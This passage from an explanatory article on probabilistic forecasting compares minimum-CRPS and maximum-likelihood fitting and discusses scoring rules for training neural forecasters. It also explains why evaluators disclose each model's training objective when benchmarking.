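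At an Alpine station, the normal distribution's tails were too thin. The likelihood fit compensated with forecasts that were too wide, so too many outcomes fell near the centre. The CRPS fit was sharper and better calibrated in the centre, but too many outcomes fell in its tails. For some forecast times, the CRPS fit's 90% intervals covered too few outcomes, while the likelihood fit's covered too many. With Student's *t* distribution, the two methods gave nearly identical and well-calibrated forecasts.

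They also simulated 5,000 forecasts and observations 1,000 times, with observations from a logistic distribution. When they fitted the correct logistic model, both methods were right on average and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a normal model, both overstated the spread relative to the true scale parameter, likelihood more so. (Part of this is only a matter of definition, because a logistic distribution's standard deviation is 1.8 times its scale parameter.)

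*Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood*, a summary of the study, describes the CRPS fit as "somewhat more robust" when the assumed tails are too thin, but the paper recommends neither method in that case because neither produces calibrated forecasts. A clear difference between the two fits is a sign that the assumed distribution is wrong, and changing the distribution helps more than changing the fitting method. Student's *t* beat the normal in 80 to 97% of the regressions, depending on the fitting method and the score.

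### Training neural forecasters

The choice of score for training a neural network often depends on how much computation it requires. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) trains a network to predict rainfall as a probability of no rain plus a mixture of three gamma distributions. It uses likelihood because likelihood has an exact formula, while the CRPS of such a mixture would need a slow approximation for every training example. It caps each example's penalty at 100 so that single extreme observations don't dominate the training. The cap provides some of the robustness of the CRPS, but an observation whose penalty exceeds it no longer affects the network.

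Sampling can reduce the compute needed for CRPS training. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) covers language models that predict numbers on a fixed grid. For these models, the CRPS is a sum of squared gaps over all the grid's thresholds. The method evaluates a few randomly chosen thresholds and divides each term by its probability of being chosen, so the estimate is right on average.

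Many networks combine several objectives, which can undo the benefits of a proper score. Frion, Drumetz and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting*, add a likelihood term to the squared error of random draws from the forecast. For a forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, that squared error averages $(\mu-y)^2+s^2$, so it penalizes any stated uncertainty. They note that without the likelihood term the spread would collapse to zero. In the simplest normal case, if the likelihood term has weight $\gamma$ and the true standard deviation is $\sigma$, the best stated value satisfies

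$$s^2+\frac{2s^4}{\gamma}=\sigma^2 ,$$

which makes $s$ too small for any finite $\gamma$.

Their model had the lowest squared error on four of six benchmark datasets but the lowest CRPS on only two. On solar power data, its squared error was slightly lower than its closest rival's (0.233 against 0.237), but its CRPS was clearly higher (0.235 against 0.186), and Frion and colleagues found its forecasts overconfident. The competing models also had different architectures, so the training objective may not fully explain these results.

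### Scoring a model on its own training objective

In the table of fitted normal distributions, each fit does better on the score used to fit it, although both use the same data and the same family of distributions. Gebetsberger and colleagues found the same in their temperature forecasts. The CRPS fit's advantage of 0.007 in CRPS is about 9% of the gap between Models A and B. An advantage of that size could determine which model ranks first in a benchmark where the leading models are less than 1% apart.

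Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, found that fitting a model with the same score used to evaluate it helps more the more misspecified the model is. But the model must still be compatible enough with the true process for the score to reward what it is meant to reward.

Training a model on the evaluation score is legitimate if that score reflects what users need, but the comparison is misleading if only one model was trained that way. To compare model designs, an evaluator can refit all the models with the same score. If refitting takes too much computation, the evaluator can report both scores and name each model's training objective, so that readers can see where a model has an advantage. *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (Wang and Rachev, 2025), for example, fits its model of stock returns by a form of likelihood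 but evaluates it with the log score, the CRPS and calibration checks. The score used to choose a network's settings or decide when to stop training should also be disclosed, because it too shapes the forecasts.

The size of a difference and its uncertainty are more informative than a p-value alone. Over 250 independent days, Model A would typically outscore Model B by 0.255 nats a day on the log score, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.33. For Models C and D, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.07, so either model could be better.
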